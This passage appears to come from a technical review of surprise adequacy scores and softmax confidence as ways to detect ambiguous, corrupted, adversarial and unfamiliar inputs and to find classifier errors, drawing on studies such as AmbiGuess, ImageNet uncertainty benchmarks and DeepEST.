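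The largest models in this research are language models for program code. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) tested 17 fine-tuned models, including CodeLLaMA-7B (about seven billion parameters). The tasks were to recognise duplicated code, security vulnerabilities and technical debt (code that its programmers have marked as needing improvement). They compared scores based on output uncertainty with scores based on internal representations, the family that includes LSA, DSA and MDSA.

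Uncertainty was effective at finding failures early, as it was on images. Scores based on internal representations were more robust for estimating a model's overall accuracy from a small labelled sample, which requires representative inputs rather than likely errors. Asgari and colleagues also found that performance varied substantially between tasks and models. The models' own accuracy ranged from 42% to 99%. CodeLLaMA-7B was right on only 44% of the inputs in a two-class task, where reversing every answer would have been more accurate. Confidence can hardly be a dependable guide to errors in a model like that, so its advantage on well-trained image classifiers may not carry over to every fine-tuned language model.

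## Experiments that separate the causes of difficulty

An error ranking combines mistakes on unfamiliar, ambiguous and adversarial inputs, so it can't show which of these a surprise score responds to. To find out, researchers need test sets in which each input is difficult for one known reason.

The cause of the difficulty also matters in practice. Weiss and colleagues, whose study of true ambiguity is the main experiment of this kind, give the example of a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows an implant, which was rare in the training data, a human expert can still label it. If an image contains too little information for even an expert to settle the question, the system should report a probability. If the picture isn't an ultrasound image, the system should refuse to answer.

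The component that makes such decisions is called a supervisor. In Weiss and Tonella's guide to uncertainty quantification, a supervisor rejects an input when its uncertainty passes a threshold. The system then does something safer, such as stopping a self-driving car at the roadside or asking a person. A supervisor can use either softmax confidence or surprise as the score it compares with its threshold.

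### How AmbiGuess makes ambiguous images

Collections of corrupted images already exist, and standard software produces adversarial ones, but truly ambiguous images are scarce. Choosing them by a network's low confidence would give confidence scores an advantage in any later comparison. An earlier collection, AmbiguousMNIST, had this weakness because its makers filtered generated digits partly by softmax entropy. Also, 37% of its supposedly ambiguous digits had a label with only one possible class.

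Weiss and colleagues' method, AmbiGuess, creates ambiguous images with autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it from them. With two numbers per image, each image becomes a point on a plane, and the autoencoder can turn any point on the plane into an image. Points midway between a cluster of 1s and a cluster of 4s tend to give images that could be either digit. AmbiGuess uses neither the network under test nor any uncertainty score to create these images.

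An autoencoder trained on all ten digits doesn't work well for making ambiguous images, because the straight line from the 0s to the 7s may run through the 4s, and a point there gives a clear 4. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. They also forced the two classes apart with a second network, called a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the encoded images from points drawn at random from two chosen clusters. The encoder learns to make its outputs hard to distinguish from those points, so the encoded images end up in the clusters. If the clusters are centred on (−3, 0) and (3, 0), for example, few training images are encoded near (0, 0), and points there are likely to give ambiguous images.

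The discriminator also supplies the labels. It estimates how likely a point is under each of the two classes, and these estimates, scaled to add up to 1, give a label such as "55% a 1, 45% a 4". To get varied images, AmbiGuess divides the area between the clusters into a grid, discards the cells whose centres aren't ambiguous enough, and draws more points from cells where a small step changes the image a lot.

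Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each of the 45 pairs of classes in MNIST and in Fashion-MNIST, and threw away those that failed their quality checks. With the rest, they produced 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 ambiguous test images for each dataset. In the test images, the two class probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the less likely class has a probability of at least 0.375.

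They then trained classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images. The classifiers' top prediction was correct for 53% of the ambiguous digits and 51% of the ambiguous clothing images, and the correct class was among their top two predictions for 98% and 94%, respectively. This is about as expected, since even a perfect classifier has to guess between two nearly equal options.

This check is weaker than it looks because the classifiers were trained on images from the same generator, with labels from the same discriminators, so their agreement with the labels partly reflects that training. Weiss and colleagues inspected sample images themselves and found both good and weak ones, but they left a proper experiment with human judges to future work.

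Classifiers trained only on ordinary images ranked the correct class in their top two for just 64% of the ambiguous digits and 49% of the ambiguous clothing images. The generated images were unfamiliar to these classifiers as well as ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues therefore used mixed training, which makes the ambiguous test images familiar and leaves ambiguity as the main difficulty. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed with mixed training, falling from 97.4% to 97.0% on MNIST and staying at 88.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

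### Scores on four kinds of difficult input

Weiss and colleagues compared 16 detectors on four test sets for each dataset: the ambiguous images, adversarial images, corrupted images, and invalid images, which have no correct label. The invalid images were pictures of clothing for the digit networks and digits for the clothing networks. The researchers trained each of four network architectures five times. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of image from ordinary test images.

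| Dataset | Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax confidence | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| MNIST | DSA | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| MNIST | LSA | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Softmax confidence | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DSA | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
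| Fashion-MNIST | MDSA | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LSA | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Softmax confidence detects ambiguous images far better than DSA and MDSA do, but DSA and MDSA are better at detecting the other three kinds. LSA is also far worse than confidence on ambiguous images, and it beats confidence on the other kinds only on Fashion-MNIST. DeepGini and entropy are within 0.01 of softmax confidence in every case.

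This table makes it very hard to believe that DSA is just a noisy version of confidence, a possibility the error rankings left open. Suppose both scores measure a single hidden quantity, difficulty, and each adds its own random error. On Fashion-MNIST, confidence ranks the ambiguous image above the ordinary one in 91% of pairs. In pairs where the ambiguous image isn't more difficult, random error would produce that order at most half the time, so the ambiguous image must be more difficult in at least 82% of pairs (82% plus half of the remaining 18% is 91%).

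Any other noisy measure of difficulty would order at least half of those 82% correctly, so its AUROC would be at least 0.41. The actual values are 0.31 for DSA, 0.32 for MDSA and 0.16 for LSA. On MNIST, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.46. MDSA and LSA are well below that, but DSA is slightly above it at 0.48. The argument assumes that the random errors follow the same pattern for every kind of image. If they don't, the score depends on the kind of image, so it measures something besides difficulty.

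DSA's results on MNIST still suggest that it measures something different from confidence. A noisier version of confidence should normally do worse on all four sets, but DSA is nearly perfect on invalid images, where confidence has an AUROC of only 0.79. DSA is at chance on the set where confidence does best.

### Why ambiguous images got low surprise scores

An AUROC of 0.16 means that LSA was lower for the ambiguous image than for the ordinary one in 84% of pairs, so the generated images usually had more typical traces than real photographs of clothing from the standard test set. Reversing the score wouldn't make it a useful general detector, because it would then rank the corrupted and invalid images last.

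The mixed training probably explains most of this. It added thousands of ambiguous images to the training data, all generated by autoencoders that describe an image with two numbers. Such images are likely to vary less than real ones, so the trace of a new ambiguous image will often lie close to a training trace. The image is then hard but familiar, like input P in the earlier worked example once a training trace lay beside it.

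DSA's denominator, which MDSA and LSA lack, may explain why its value on MNIST is closer to 0.5 than theirs. An ambiguous image often has training traces of both classes around it, so the distance from its nearest neighbour to another class is short. Dividing by this short distance raises DSA, which partly offsets the image's closeness to that neighbour.

These results are also evidence against the idea that surprise measures closeness to the decision boundary. For 95% of the ambiguous digits, the networks gave their two highest probabilities to the intended pair of classes, and they then chose correctly only about half the time. Most of these digits must therefore have been near the boundary between the two classes. Weiss and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the success of the softmax scores. But none of the surprise scores ranked the ambiguous images above ordinary ones, not even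 DSA, which testers often describe as sensitive to boundaries.

Adversarial change isn't a much better explanation. DSA and MDSA detect attacked images well, but they detect corrupted and invalid images about as well, even though those weren't designed to fool a network. Unfamiliarity would explain why they detect all three kinds of image.

One of the other detectors Weiss and colleagues included, an autoencoder, gives some independent support for this. Surprise values have no ground truth, so a measure of unfamiliarity that does not use the classifier is a useful comparison. The autoencoder learns to rebuild the training images and flags any image it rebuilds badly. On MNIST, its AUROC was 0.62 for ambiguous images, 0.95 for adversarial ones, 0.84 for corrupted ones and 1.00 for invalid ones, which is fairly close to the pattern for DSA and MDSA.

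The agreement is weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The autoencoder scored at chance (0.49) on the invalid images, probably because a network that can rebuild detailed clothing can also rebuild simple digits. DSA and MDSA scored 0.90 and 0.95 on the same images. Neither approach can therefore be used to check the other on every dataset.

Disagreement among separately trained networks should also, in theory, respond to gaps in training and ignore ambiguity, but in this study it didn't separate the two so cleanly. The version that isolates disagreement had an AUROC of 0.84 for both ambiguous and corrupted digits. On Fashion-MNIST, its AUROC was 0.57 for ambiguous images and 0.76 for corrupted ones.

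### Reservations about the comparison

Because of the mixed training, the ambiguous column supports only the claim that surprise scores don't rise with ambiguity when the network has seen plenty of similar ambiguous examples. An ambiguous scrawl of a kind absent from training might well get a high surprise score because it would be unfamiliar. The values far below 0.5, in particular, may be specific to this design. On a dataset where ambiguous examples are rare, surprise might have no relation to ambiguity, or a weakly positive one.

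The paper has a separate results table for each of the four architectures, but all four tables contain the same means and differ only in their standard deviations. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the fully connected network was 91% accurate on ordinary digits and the other three were 99% accurate. Weiss and colleagues report that the findings were consistent across architectures, but readers can't confirm this from the tables. The results do seem stable across repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.015.

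Two versions of the paper also report different results for the invalid MNIST images. In the text of one, every detector except LSA has an AUROC close to 1.0, but in the tables of the other, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.79. If the first is right, DSA and MDSA have no real advantage over softmax confidence on those images. The crossed pattern would still hold, because it also appears in the other MNIST columns and throughout Fashion-MNIST.

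Both tasks use small greyscale images. Weiss and colleagues chose them because simple images let them separate the causes cleanly, and they accept that the results may not hold on harder data. AmbiGuess depends on autoencoders being easy to train, which is a much safer assumption for digits than for photographs.

Finally, a corrupted digit counts as a positive case in the AUROC figures even if the network classifies it correctly, so none of them measures how well a score finds mistakes.

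### Detecting corruption and finding errors

That choice of positive cases largely explains the apparent conflict with the error rankings. On corrupted MNIST, DSA is better than confidence at spotting corrupted digits but worse at ranking errors. Both can be true because the networks in Weiss and Tonella's prioritization study still classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly. Those digits should rank high when the goal is to find corruption, but below the misclassified digits when the goal is to find errors.

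A score that detected corruption and nothing else would have an AUROC of only about 0.73 for errors, as calculated earlier. The table compares the measured results with that score and with its counterpart, which ranks every misclassified digit above every correctly classified one and is otherwise random.

| Score | AUROC for corruption | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect corruption detector | 1.00 | 0.73 |
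| Perfect error detector | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| DSA | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.78 | 0.91 |

A perfect error detector would be almost useless for spotting corruption, and a perfect corruption detector would find errors only moderately well. DSA looks more like the corruption detector and confidence more like the error detector, though neither matches exactly. The measured values in the two columns come from different studies with different networks, so small differences between them mean little.

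On Fashion-MNIST, however, detecting corruption explains only part of DSA's ability to find errors. The networks in the prioritization study misclassified about 46% of the corrupted images, and a perfect corruption detector would have an AUROC of about 0.72 for finding errors. DSA's AUROC was about 0.80, so it must also have tended to rank misclassified images above correctly classified ones within the corrupted group, the ordinary group, or both.

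The two lists become more similar when the network gets nearly all of the unusual inputs wrong. No digit is a correct label for a picture of a shoe, so every invalid image given to a digit classifier counts as a failure. If a tester expects many such inputs, DSA or MDSA should find failures sooner than confidence, at least on these tasks. The same is true of successful adversarial attacks that leave the network confident.

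*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues generally for keeping the lists apart. It distinguishes an outlier label, which records whether an input came from outside the training distribution, from a failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong. In one of its examples, a classifier that tells apes from bears receives a photograph of an ape from a breed absent in training. If the classifier answers "ape", it has not failed, and whether the photograph is an outlier is a matter of opinion.

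The paper also argues against using AUROC for error detection to compare methods that change the classifier. A method that requires retraining produces a different set of errors, and it may score well only because its extra errors are easy to detect. This problem doesn't affect comparisons of surprise with softmax confidence on a single trained network, because the errors are the same for both scores.

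To compare methods fairly, the paper measures the error rate on the inputs that remain after a detector filters out the most doubtful ones, and averages it over every possible threshold. Its benchmark includes wildlife camera photographs, 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and classes left out of training. Plain softmax confidence was the best method overall, which supports using it as the default for finding errors on a much wider range of data than MNIST. Activation distance could still be better on invalid images, because the best method overall need not be the best on every kind of input.

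### Checks on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) is the best test of the crossed pattern on larger data. It evaluated 18 methods on ImageNet, including a version of the Mahalanobis distance. The experiments used a 50-layer network that was 78.5% accurate and repeated each final run with five random seeds. They tested separately whether each method could detect corrupted images, predict disagreement among human labellers, and predict the network's errors.

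The Mahalanobis method distinguished corrupted images from ordinary ones better than any other method tested. The corruption reduced the network's accuracy by 27%, so the network still classified more than half of the corrupted images correctly.

Mucsányi and colleagues measured an image's ambiguity by how much annotators disagreed about it, using a set of new ImageNet labels from several annotators per image. Nearly all the methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with this disagreement, but the Mahalanobis method had none. The Mahalanobis method was also poor at predicting errors on ordinary images, where most of the other methods had an AUROC within 0.014 of the plain softmax baseline's.

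The ImageNet results broadly match those from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but with natural photographs and no artificial ambiguous images in training. The main difference is that the distance was unrelated to ambiguity on ImageNet, while the surprise scores were mostly well below 0.5 on the AmbiGuess images. This is consistent with the suspicion that the mixed training caused the low values.

Using two quite different scores worked better than splitting one into parts. The Mahalanobis distance and the baseline's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues tested several methods meant to split a network's uncertainty into one part for ambiguity and another for gaps in training, and on ImageNet the two parts had a correlation of at least 0.78 for every method.

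The study by Mucsányi and colleagues is good evidence that activation distance and confidence differ, but weaker evidence that distance reliably detects unfamiliar images. They tuned the Mahalanobis method on images with exactly the strength of corruption that they later tested, and it no longer led at the next strength up. The method also alters each input slightly before measuring the distance, which MDSA doesn't do. DDU, a related method that also measures how densely training traces fill a region, was the worst of all the methods at detecting corruption, with an AUROC of 0.675.

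On ImageNet, confidence remained good at finding errors as the corruption got stronger. Accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for predicting errors stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-10, error prediction got worse as accuracy fell. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed substantially between the two datasets on 9 of 13 tasks, so results from small images need checking on larger ones.

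Li and colleagues tested the other half of the pattern, that confidence distinguishes poorly between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label can be correct. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about ordinary ones, even though the ambiguous photographs come from the same source as the training data. Output uncertainty separated them from images of classes that ImageNet lacks with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks could also be quite certain about unfamiliar images. On pictures of striped textures, the uncertainty scores did about as well as chance.

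### The case against activation distance as a measure of unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting both the claim that confidence measures ambiguity and the claim that surprise measures unfamiliarity.

Li and colleagues argue in part that the traces may not contain the necessary information. The dogs that a network confused with cats were a small example of this. To look for the same problem on ImageNet, they trained a simple linear classifier on the last-layer features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. It still made many mistakes on difficult unfamiliar images. Even with features from a very large vision model, pre-trained on images from across the internet, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Surprise scores are set up without any examples of the unfamiliar images, so they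 should do worse.

They did do worse, and much of the gap arises because a distance counts every direction in the space of traces, while only some directions distinguish familiar images from a particular kind of unfamiliar one. Li and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only the most useful directions, which they chose with the help of the unfamiliar images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

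A tester can't do the same, because the useful directions depend on which novel inputs appear. In one network, keeping the 32 directions that best exposed unknown ImageNet-like classes made the distance worse at detecting textures and nature photographs. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that directions with little variance were the most useful for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but there is no reason to expect those directions to be the most useful for every other kind of novelty.

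The third part is mathematical and would apply even if we could describe the training traces perfectly. Let p(h) be the density of trace h in the training data and q(h) its density in some new source of inputs. By Bayes' rule, the best evidence that an input came from the new source is the ratio q(h)/p(h). LSA estimates only −log p(h). Without q(h), we can't tell whether a trace with low p(h) is typical of the new source or an unusual member of the old one.

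Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single activation. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on 0 for familiar inputs and one centred on 2 for new inputs, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect surprise score rises with distance from 0 in either direction, so it is the same for −2 and 2, although new inputs are far more likely to produce 2. Its AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.92 for a score that simply rises with the activation. A surprise score centred far below zero can match that better ranking, but it describes the familiar data very badly.

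Li and colleagues found a similar effect with real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the features of a 50-layer network, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did so, the Gaussians fit the training data steadily worse but detected unfamiliar images steadily better. A more accurate estimate of where the training traces lie can therefore make surprise a worse detector.

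The linear classifier's remaining error is a useful estimate of what the features lack, but it is not a strict limit on every feature-based method, as Li and colleagues treat it. A linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. If unfamiliar traces surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, no flat boundary would separate them, but distance from the centre easily would. The experiment also used only the last hidden layer, and testers can compute surprise at earlier layers, which may have kept more information about the image.

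The hardest cases in the study are also images of new classes that resemble the old ones, as dogs resemble cats. Noise and blur, by contrast, can disturb the features that the network uses. This may be why DSA and MDSA detected corrupted images reasonably well on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even though the Mahalanobis distance fails on images of dogs.

The unfamiliarity account therefore remains plausible only in its narrower form, where unfamiliarity is defined by the network's own features. A high score suggests that something about an input is new to the network, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the training data covered that input.

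## Whether surprise adds information once confidence is known

Weiss and colleagues found that the scores best at detecting ambiguous images are worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. That difference need not help a tester who is looking for mistakes. What matters then is whether, of two inputs with the same softmax confidence, the more surprising one is more likely to be wrong. With E for an error, c for the confidence and s for the surprise score, surprise adds information if

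P(E | c, s) ≠ P(E | c)

for a worthwhile share of inputs.

### Error rates within a confidence band

The most direct test is to group inputs by confidence and compare the error rates of more and less surprising inputs within each group. Suppose 1,000 inputs have a confidence above 0.99 and the network gets 20 of them wrong. If surprise were irrelevant, the 100 most surprising inputs would contain about 2 of the 20 errors. If they contain 12 instead, the error rate is 12% among those 100 inputs and 0.9% among the other 900. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries.

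A tester who sorts by confidence leaves all 1,000 of these inputs until last and may never reach them. If the tester labelled the 100 most surprising ones, they would find 12 confident mistakes. Surprise could be this useful even if it ordered all the other inputs at random and so was much worse than confidence at finding mistakes over the whole list.

The gain would barely change the usual summary figures. Suppose the 1,000 inputs belong to a test set of 10,000 on which the network makes 1,000 errors. Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives 9 million pairs, and only 19,600 of them have both inputs in the confident band. If the order within the band was random before, moving the 100 surprising inputs to its front raises the AUROC by about 0.0006.

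The width of the band matters, though. Within the same band, a prediction with a confidence of 0.99 may be far more likely to be wrong than one with 0.99999. The 100 most surprising inputs might be the 100 with the lowest confidence, in which case surprise adds no information. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer errors in each.

Rounding causes a similar problem at the highest confidences. Many inputs have a computed confidence of exactly 1 although their logits differ, so surprise could seem to add information when it only ranks these inputs in an order already available from the logits. Grouping inputs by the gap between their top two logits avoids this.

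The predicted class can also confound the comparison. Suppose a clothing classifier is wrong more often when it predicts "shirt" than "trousers", even at equal confidence, and images it labels as shirts also get higher surprise scores. Surprise would then predict errors within a confidence band only because it varies with the predicted class, which the tester already knows.

### A model with both scores

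Another test is to fit two models of the chance of error, one with confidence alone and one with both scores. A logistic regression with both would be

log[P(E) / (1 − P(E))] = β₀ + β₁c + β₂s

The comparison has to use inputs left out of the fitting, because adding a variable never worsens the best fit to the original data. It should also model the effect of confidence as a flexible curve rather than a straight line.

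This test uses all the data instead of cutting it into bands, but using a single β₂ means assuming that surprise matters equally at every level of confidence. If surprise matters only above 0.99, as in the example, averaging across confidence levels may hide the effect unless β₂ can vary with confidence.

Weiss and Tonella mention NIRVANA, a tool that trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on several uncertainty scores to predict when a network is wrong. Someone could add LSA or DSA to the inputs of such a tool and measure whether its predictions improve.

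### Why a high correlation would not settle the matter

The easiest test is to correlate surprise with one minus confidence, which requires no labels. If the two scores rank all inputs identically, surprise adds no information. If the rank correlation is less than perfect, the question remains open.

Suppose surprise ranks the 10,000 test inputs in the same order as one minus confidence, except among the 1,000 most confident inputs. Spearman's rank correlation between the two measures is then at least 0.998, however surprise orders those 1,000. Error rates of 12% and 0.9% can therefore occur in the same confidence band even when the correlation is nearly perfect.

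A simple statistical model shows that more correlation doesn't even have to mean less added information. Suppose both scores follow bell curves with the same spread for errors as for correct predictions. Let d₁ be the distance between the two averages for uncertainty, in standard deviations, and d₂ the same distance for surprise. If the scores have a correlation of r within each group, the best weighted sum of the two separates the groups by d, where

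d² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂) / (1 − r²)

In Weiss and Tonella's prioritization study, the AUROC for errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images is roughly 0.80 for confidence and 0.66 for DSA. If confidence and surprise have these values, the AUROC of their best combination depends on r as follows.

| Correlation within each group | AUROC of the best combination |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 |
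| 0.90 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.49, surprise adds nothing. Above that it helps again, but in the opposite direction, because at equal confidence the more surprising input is now less likely to be wrong. This could happen if something fairly harmless, such as a faint blur, raised both surprise and uncertainty. A high surprise score would then partly explain the low confidence. Real scores don't follow bell curves this closely, but the example shows that the correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether surprise adds information.

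A low correlation between surprise and confidence doesn't show whether surprise adds information, since a random number is also uncorrelated with confidence and adds none. In Mucsányi and colleagues' ImageNet study, the Mahalanobis distance was weakly related to softmax uncertainty but was also poor at predicting errors.

### Adding trace information to softmax confidence

The most informative study of a combined score is Xia and Bouganis's *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022). They tested errors and unfamiliar images separately on the same networks. They wanted a system to reject both its own likely mistakes and images from classes it wasn't trained on, so they aimed to detect more unfamiliar images without getting worse at detecting mistakes.

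They added either the residual from ViM or the summed sizes of the activations, both computed from the last hidden layer. Neither is LSA, DSA or MDSA, though the residual, like those scores, measures a departure from the training traces.

Let u be one minus the softmax confidence, and let t say how typical the trace is: 0 for the average familiar input, and −3 for one that is three standard deviations towards the unusual end. The combined uncertainty is then

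u × (1 + exp(−t − 3))

For a typical trace, the factor in brackets is 1.05, so inputs rank almost as they would by confidence alone. The factor is 2 at t = −3 and about 21 at t = −6. An input with a confidence of 0.99 and a trace six standard deviations out therefore has the same combined uncertainty, 0.21, as an input with a confidence of 0.80 and a typical trace.

Xia and Bouganis trained three types of network, five times each, on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC values for the 50-layer ResNet. In every column, the negative cases are correctly classified familiar images.

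| Score | Errors on familiar images | Unfamiliar images, mean of nine sets | Random noise | Textures | New classes similar to known ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.904 | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.929 | 0.856 |
| Residual | 0.476 | 0.585 | 0.913 | 0.828 | 0.443 |
| Both combined | at least 0.902 | 0.926 | 0.982 | 0.960 | 0.855 |

The combination detects unfamiliar images better on average, but random noise alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the improvement. On new classes that resemble the known ones, the residual performs worse than chance and the combination doesn't improve detection. The formula limits the damage when the residual fails, because it barely changes the ranking of inputs with ordinary traces.

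Adding a trace score doesn't improve the detection of errors on familiar images. Xia and Bouganis expected this, since neither trace score uses the weights that produce the class probabilities, and they chose the formula so that the trace would matter only when it is very unusual. They also plotted the two scores together and found that the trace didn't help to separate correct from incorrect predictions. This is good evidence against a large benefit on familiar images, but it isn't a full test, because the formula can only raise the uncertainty of unusual traces and its settings don't come from labelled errors. It would miss other relationships, such as unusual traces making errors less likely.

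A combination can make errors harder to find. ViM, for example, averages 0.923 on the same nine sets of unfamiliar images but only 0.806 on errors. Most of that loss comes from its other component, the sum of the exponentiated logits, which reaches only 0.821 on errors by itself. Xia and Bouganis found that detectors of this kind often look better at spotting unfamiliar images because their scores for wrong predictions on familiar images are closer to their scores for correct ones, which also makes the wrong predictions harder to detect.

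Whether combining scores helps therefore depends on the mix of inputs. In these experiments, softmax confidence alone worked best when ordinary errors accounted for most of the penalty, but the combined scores overtook it as the share of unfamiliar images grew.

### Reading density and entropy separately

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses both kinds of score separately. The method fits a Gaussian to each class's training traces and checks how dense the training data are around a new trace. If the density is low, the system shouldn't trust the prediction. If it is high, the softmax entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous.

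Disagreement between networks gives a reason to expect confident mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two separately trained networks each output probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for an ambiguous digit. For an unfamiliar image, one outputs 0.99 and 0.01, while the other outputs 0.01 and 0.99. The average output is the same for both images, but the networks disagree only about the unfamiliar one, and each is confident about it. In general, if two inputs have equally uncertain average outputs, at least one network must be less uncertain about the input that causes more disagreement. A tester with only that network can't detect the problem from its softmax output. The activation trace might reveal it, unless the network has mapped the unfamiliar image onto familiar activations.

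It would be simpler to get both quantities from one statistical model of the traces. Mukhoti and colleagues explain why that generally doesn't work. A joint model q of the label y and the trace h satisfies

log q(y, h) = log q(y | h) + log q(h)

The first term on the right concerns which label goes with a trace, and the second concerns how common the trace is. Settings that maximize one term usually don't maximize the other, so fitting the sum is a compromise. DDU therefore takes the label probabilities from the network's softmax and uses the Gaussians only for density.

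Averaged over 25 training runs on CIFAR-10, trace density separated house numbers from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for softmax entropy. For small ImageNet-style photographs, the values were 0.911 and 0.884. The density figures come from networks trained with an extra constraint that keeps distances between traces related to distances between inputs. The entropy figures come from networks without it, but the two kinds were almost equally accurate. On a harder test, which used ImageNet networks and photographs chosen to fool them, density reached only 0.594 for a 50-layer ResNet, and entropy was at chance. Density reached only 0.517 for a VGG-16 network, which had neither the constraint nor the skip connections the constraint relies on.

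This comparison is between density and entropy, not between entropy alone and the two combined, and it counts unfamiliar images as the positive cases. The main experiments don't test whether density helps to find errors on nominal images. DDU's poor results on corrupted ImageNet images also give reason to doubt how well the advantage generalizes.

*probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, also keeps the two quantities separate. Its default version of DDU offers no combined score. To reject predictions that are likely to be wrong, the library uses softmax entropy, not trace density.

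### Combining density and uncertainty against attacks

Density seems to add information on adversarial images. Feinman and colleagues combined density with dropout uncertainty, and the combined detector beat either measure alone. They published AUROC values only for the combined detector, so the size of the gain isn't available.

The results for single attacks suggest how much each score contributes to detection. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.954 against BIM-B. That attack usually makes the network more certain while lowering the density, so nearly all the useful evidence must come from density. Against FGSM, where each score changed in the expected direction in only about 70% of cases, the combined detector's AUROC was 0.722.

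This is the type of fitted joint model needed to answer the question, but its uncertainty measure came from dropout rather than softmax confidence, and its positive cases were attacked images rather than ordinary mistakes. The detector was also trained on examples of the same attacks it later had to detect, which a tester wouldn't normally have.

### Sampling inputs to estimate accuracy

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, combine confidence directly with DSA. Their method, DeepEST, chooses a small set of inputs for people to label. The set should contain many errors but still give a sound estimate of the network's overall accuracy. One version estimates the chance of a correct prediction as

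P = confidence × (1 − DSA)

with DSA rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An input with a confidence of 0.99 and a rescaled DSA of 0.8 gets 0.20, and one with a confidence of 0.60 and a DSA of 0.1 gets 0.54. DeepEST would therefore treat the confident but surprising input as the more likely mistake.

Guerriero and colleagues expected a combination of confidence and distance to be more stable across networks and datasets because each score has its own weakness. Confidence is a good guide if the training data match the data the network receives in use, but it can fail if they don't. Distance fails when an input closely resembles many training examples but belongs to a different class.

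Multiplying the two treats the rescaled DSA as a probability, which it isn't. If the rescaling divides by the largest value, for instance, one input with a DSA of 20 would give every input with a DSA below 1 a rescaled score below 0.05. The product would then be almost the same as confidence alone.

DeepEST limits the harm from a bad score. It picks the first input at random, then picks each later input at random with a probability of 20% and otherwise uses the score. It also corrects the accuracy estimate for the inputs' unequal chances of being chosen. A useless score therefore wastes labels and makes the estimate less precise, but doesn't bias it.

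Guerriero and colleagues report that DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing sampling methods with the same number of labels. They also tested versions based on confidence alone, DSA alone and LSA alone. The 5-to-30-fold figure compares DeepEST with the existing methods, so it isn't evidence that adding DSA to confidence finds more errors than confidence alone.

Asgari and colleagues' results with code models suggest that surprise may also be more useful for estimating accuracy than for finding errors. *DeepSample* (2024), a family of sampling methods for estimating accuracy, can group unlabelled inputs by confidence and sample from each group. A tester who labelled the sampled inputs and recorded their LSA or DSA could then compare the error rates of more and less surprising inputs within each group, though a small sample will rarely contain enough confident mistakes for this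 comparison.

### The within-band test for LSA and DSA

None of the results so far gives error rates by LSA or DSA among inputs of equal confidence. Studies that calculate both surprise and uncertainty scores on the same inputs usually compare them as alternatives. For example, Kim and Yoo's *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models* plots separate accuracy curves for LSA, DSA, MDSA and softmax entropy on text classifiers. On news topics and film reviews, accuracy fell as any of the four scores rose. Separate curves don't show whether surprise would have caught mistakes that entropy missed.

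The missing experiment requires a test set with many confident errors. Suppose a confidence band contains 1,000 inputs and 20 errors. If the error rate were twice as high among the 100 most surprising inputs, they would include 4 errors instead of the expected 2, but chance alone would produce 4 or more about 13% of the time. Kim and colleagues' MNIST network made only 64 errors, far too few to divide into bands, whereas their ImageNet network made 11,860.

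The experimenter would use one part of the labelled data to choose the layer and any neuron filter, and to fit a flexible model that predicts the network's errors from its predicted class and all its logits. They would then sort the remaining inputs into narrow groups by predicted chance of error and, within each group, compare the error rate of the most surprising tenth with that of the rest. Shuffling the surprise scores within each group many times would show how large a difference could arise by chance. The experimenter would need to repeat the test on several trained copies of the network, because surprise scores vary between copies.

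The analysis should allow for higher surprise to go with either more errors or fewer. Kim and Yoo tested networks that label words as names of people, places or organizations. For some labels, the networks were right more often on words with higher LSA. Kim and Yoo suspect this happens because the traces of a single label form several clusters, which the standard scores describe badly. Measuring surprise against the nearest cluster often worked better.

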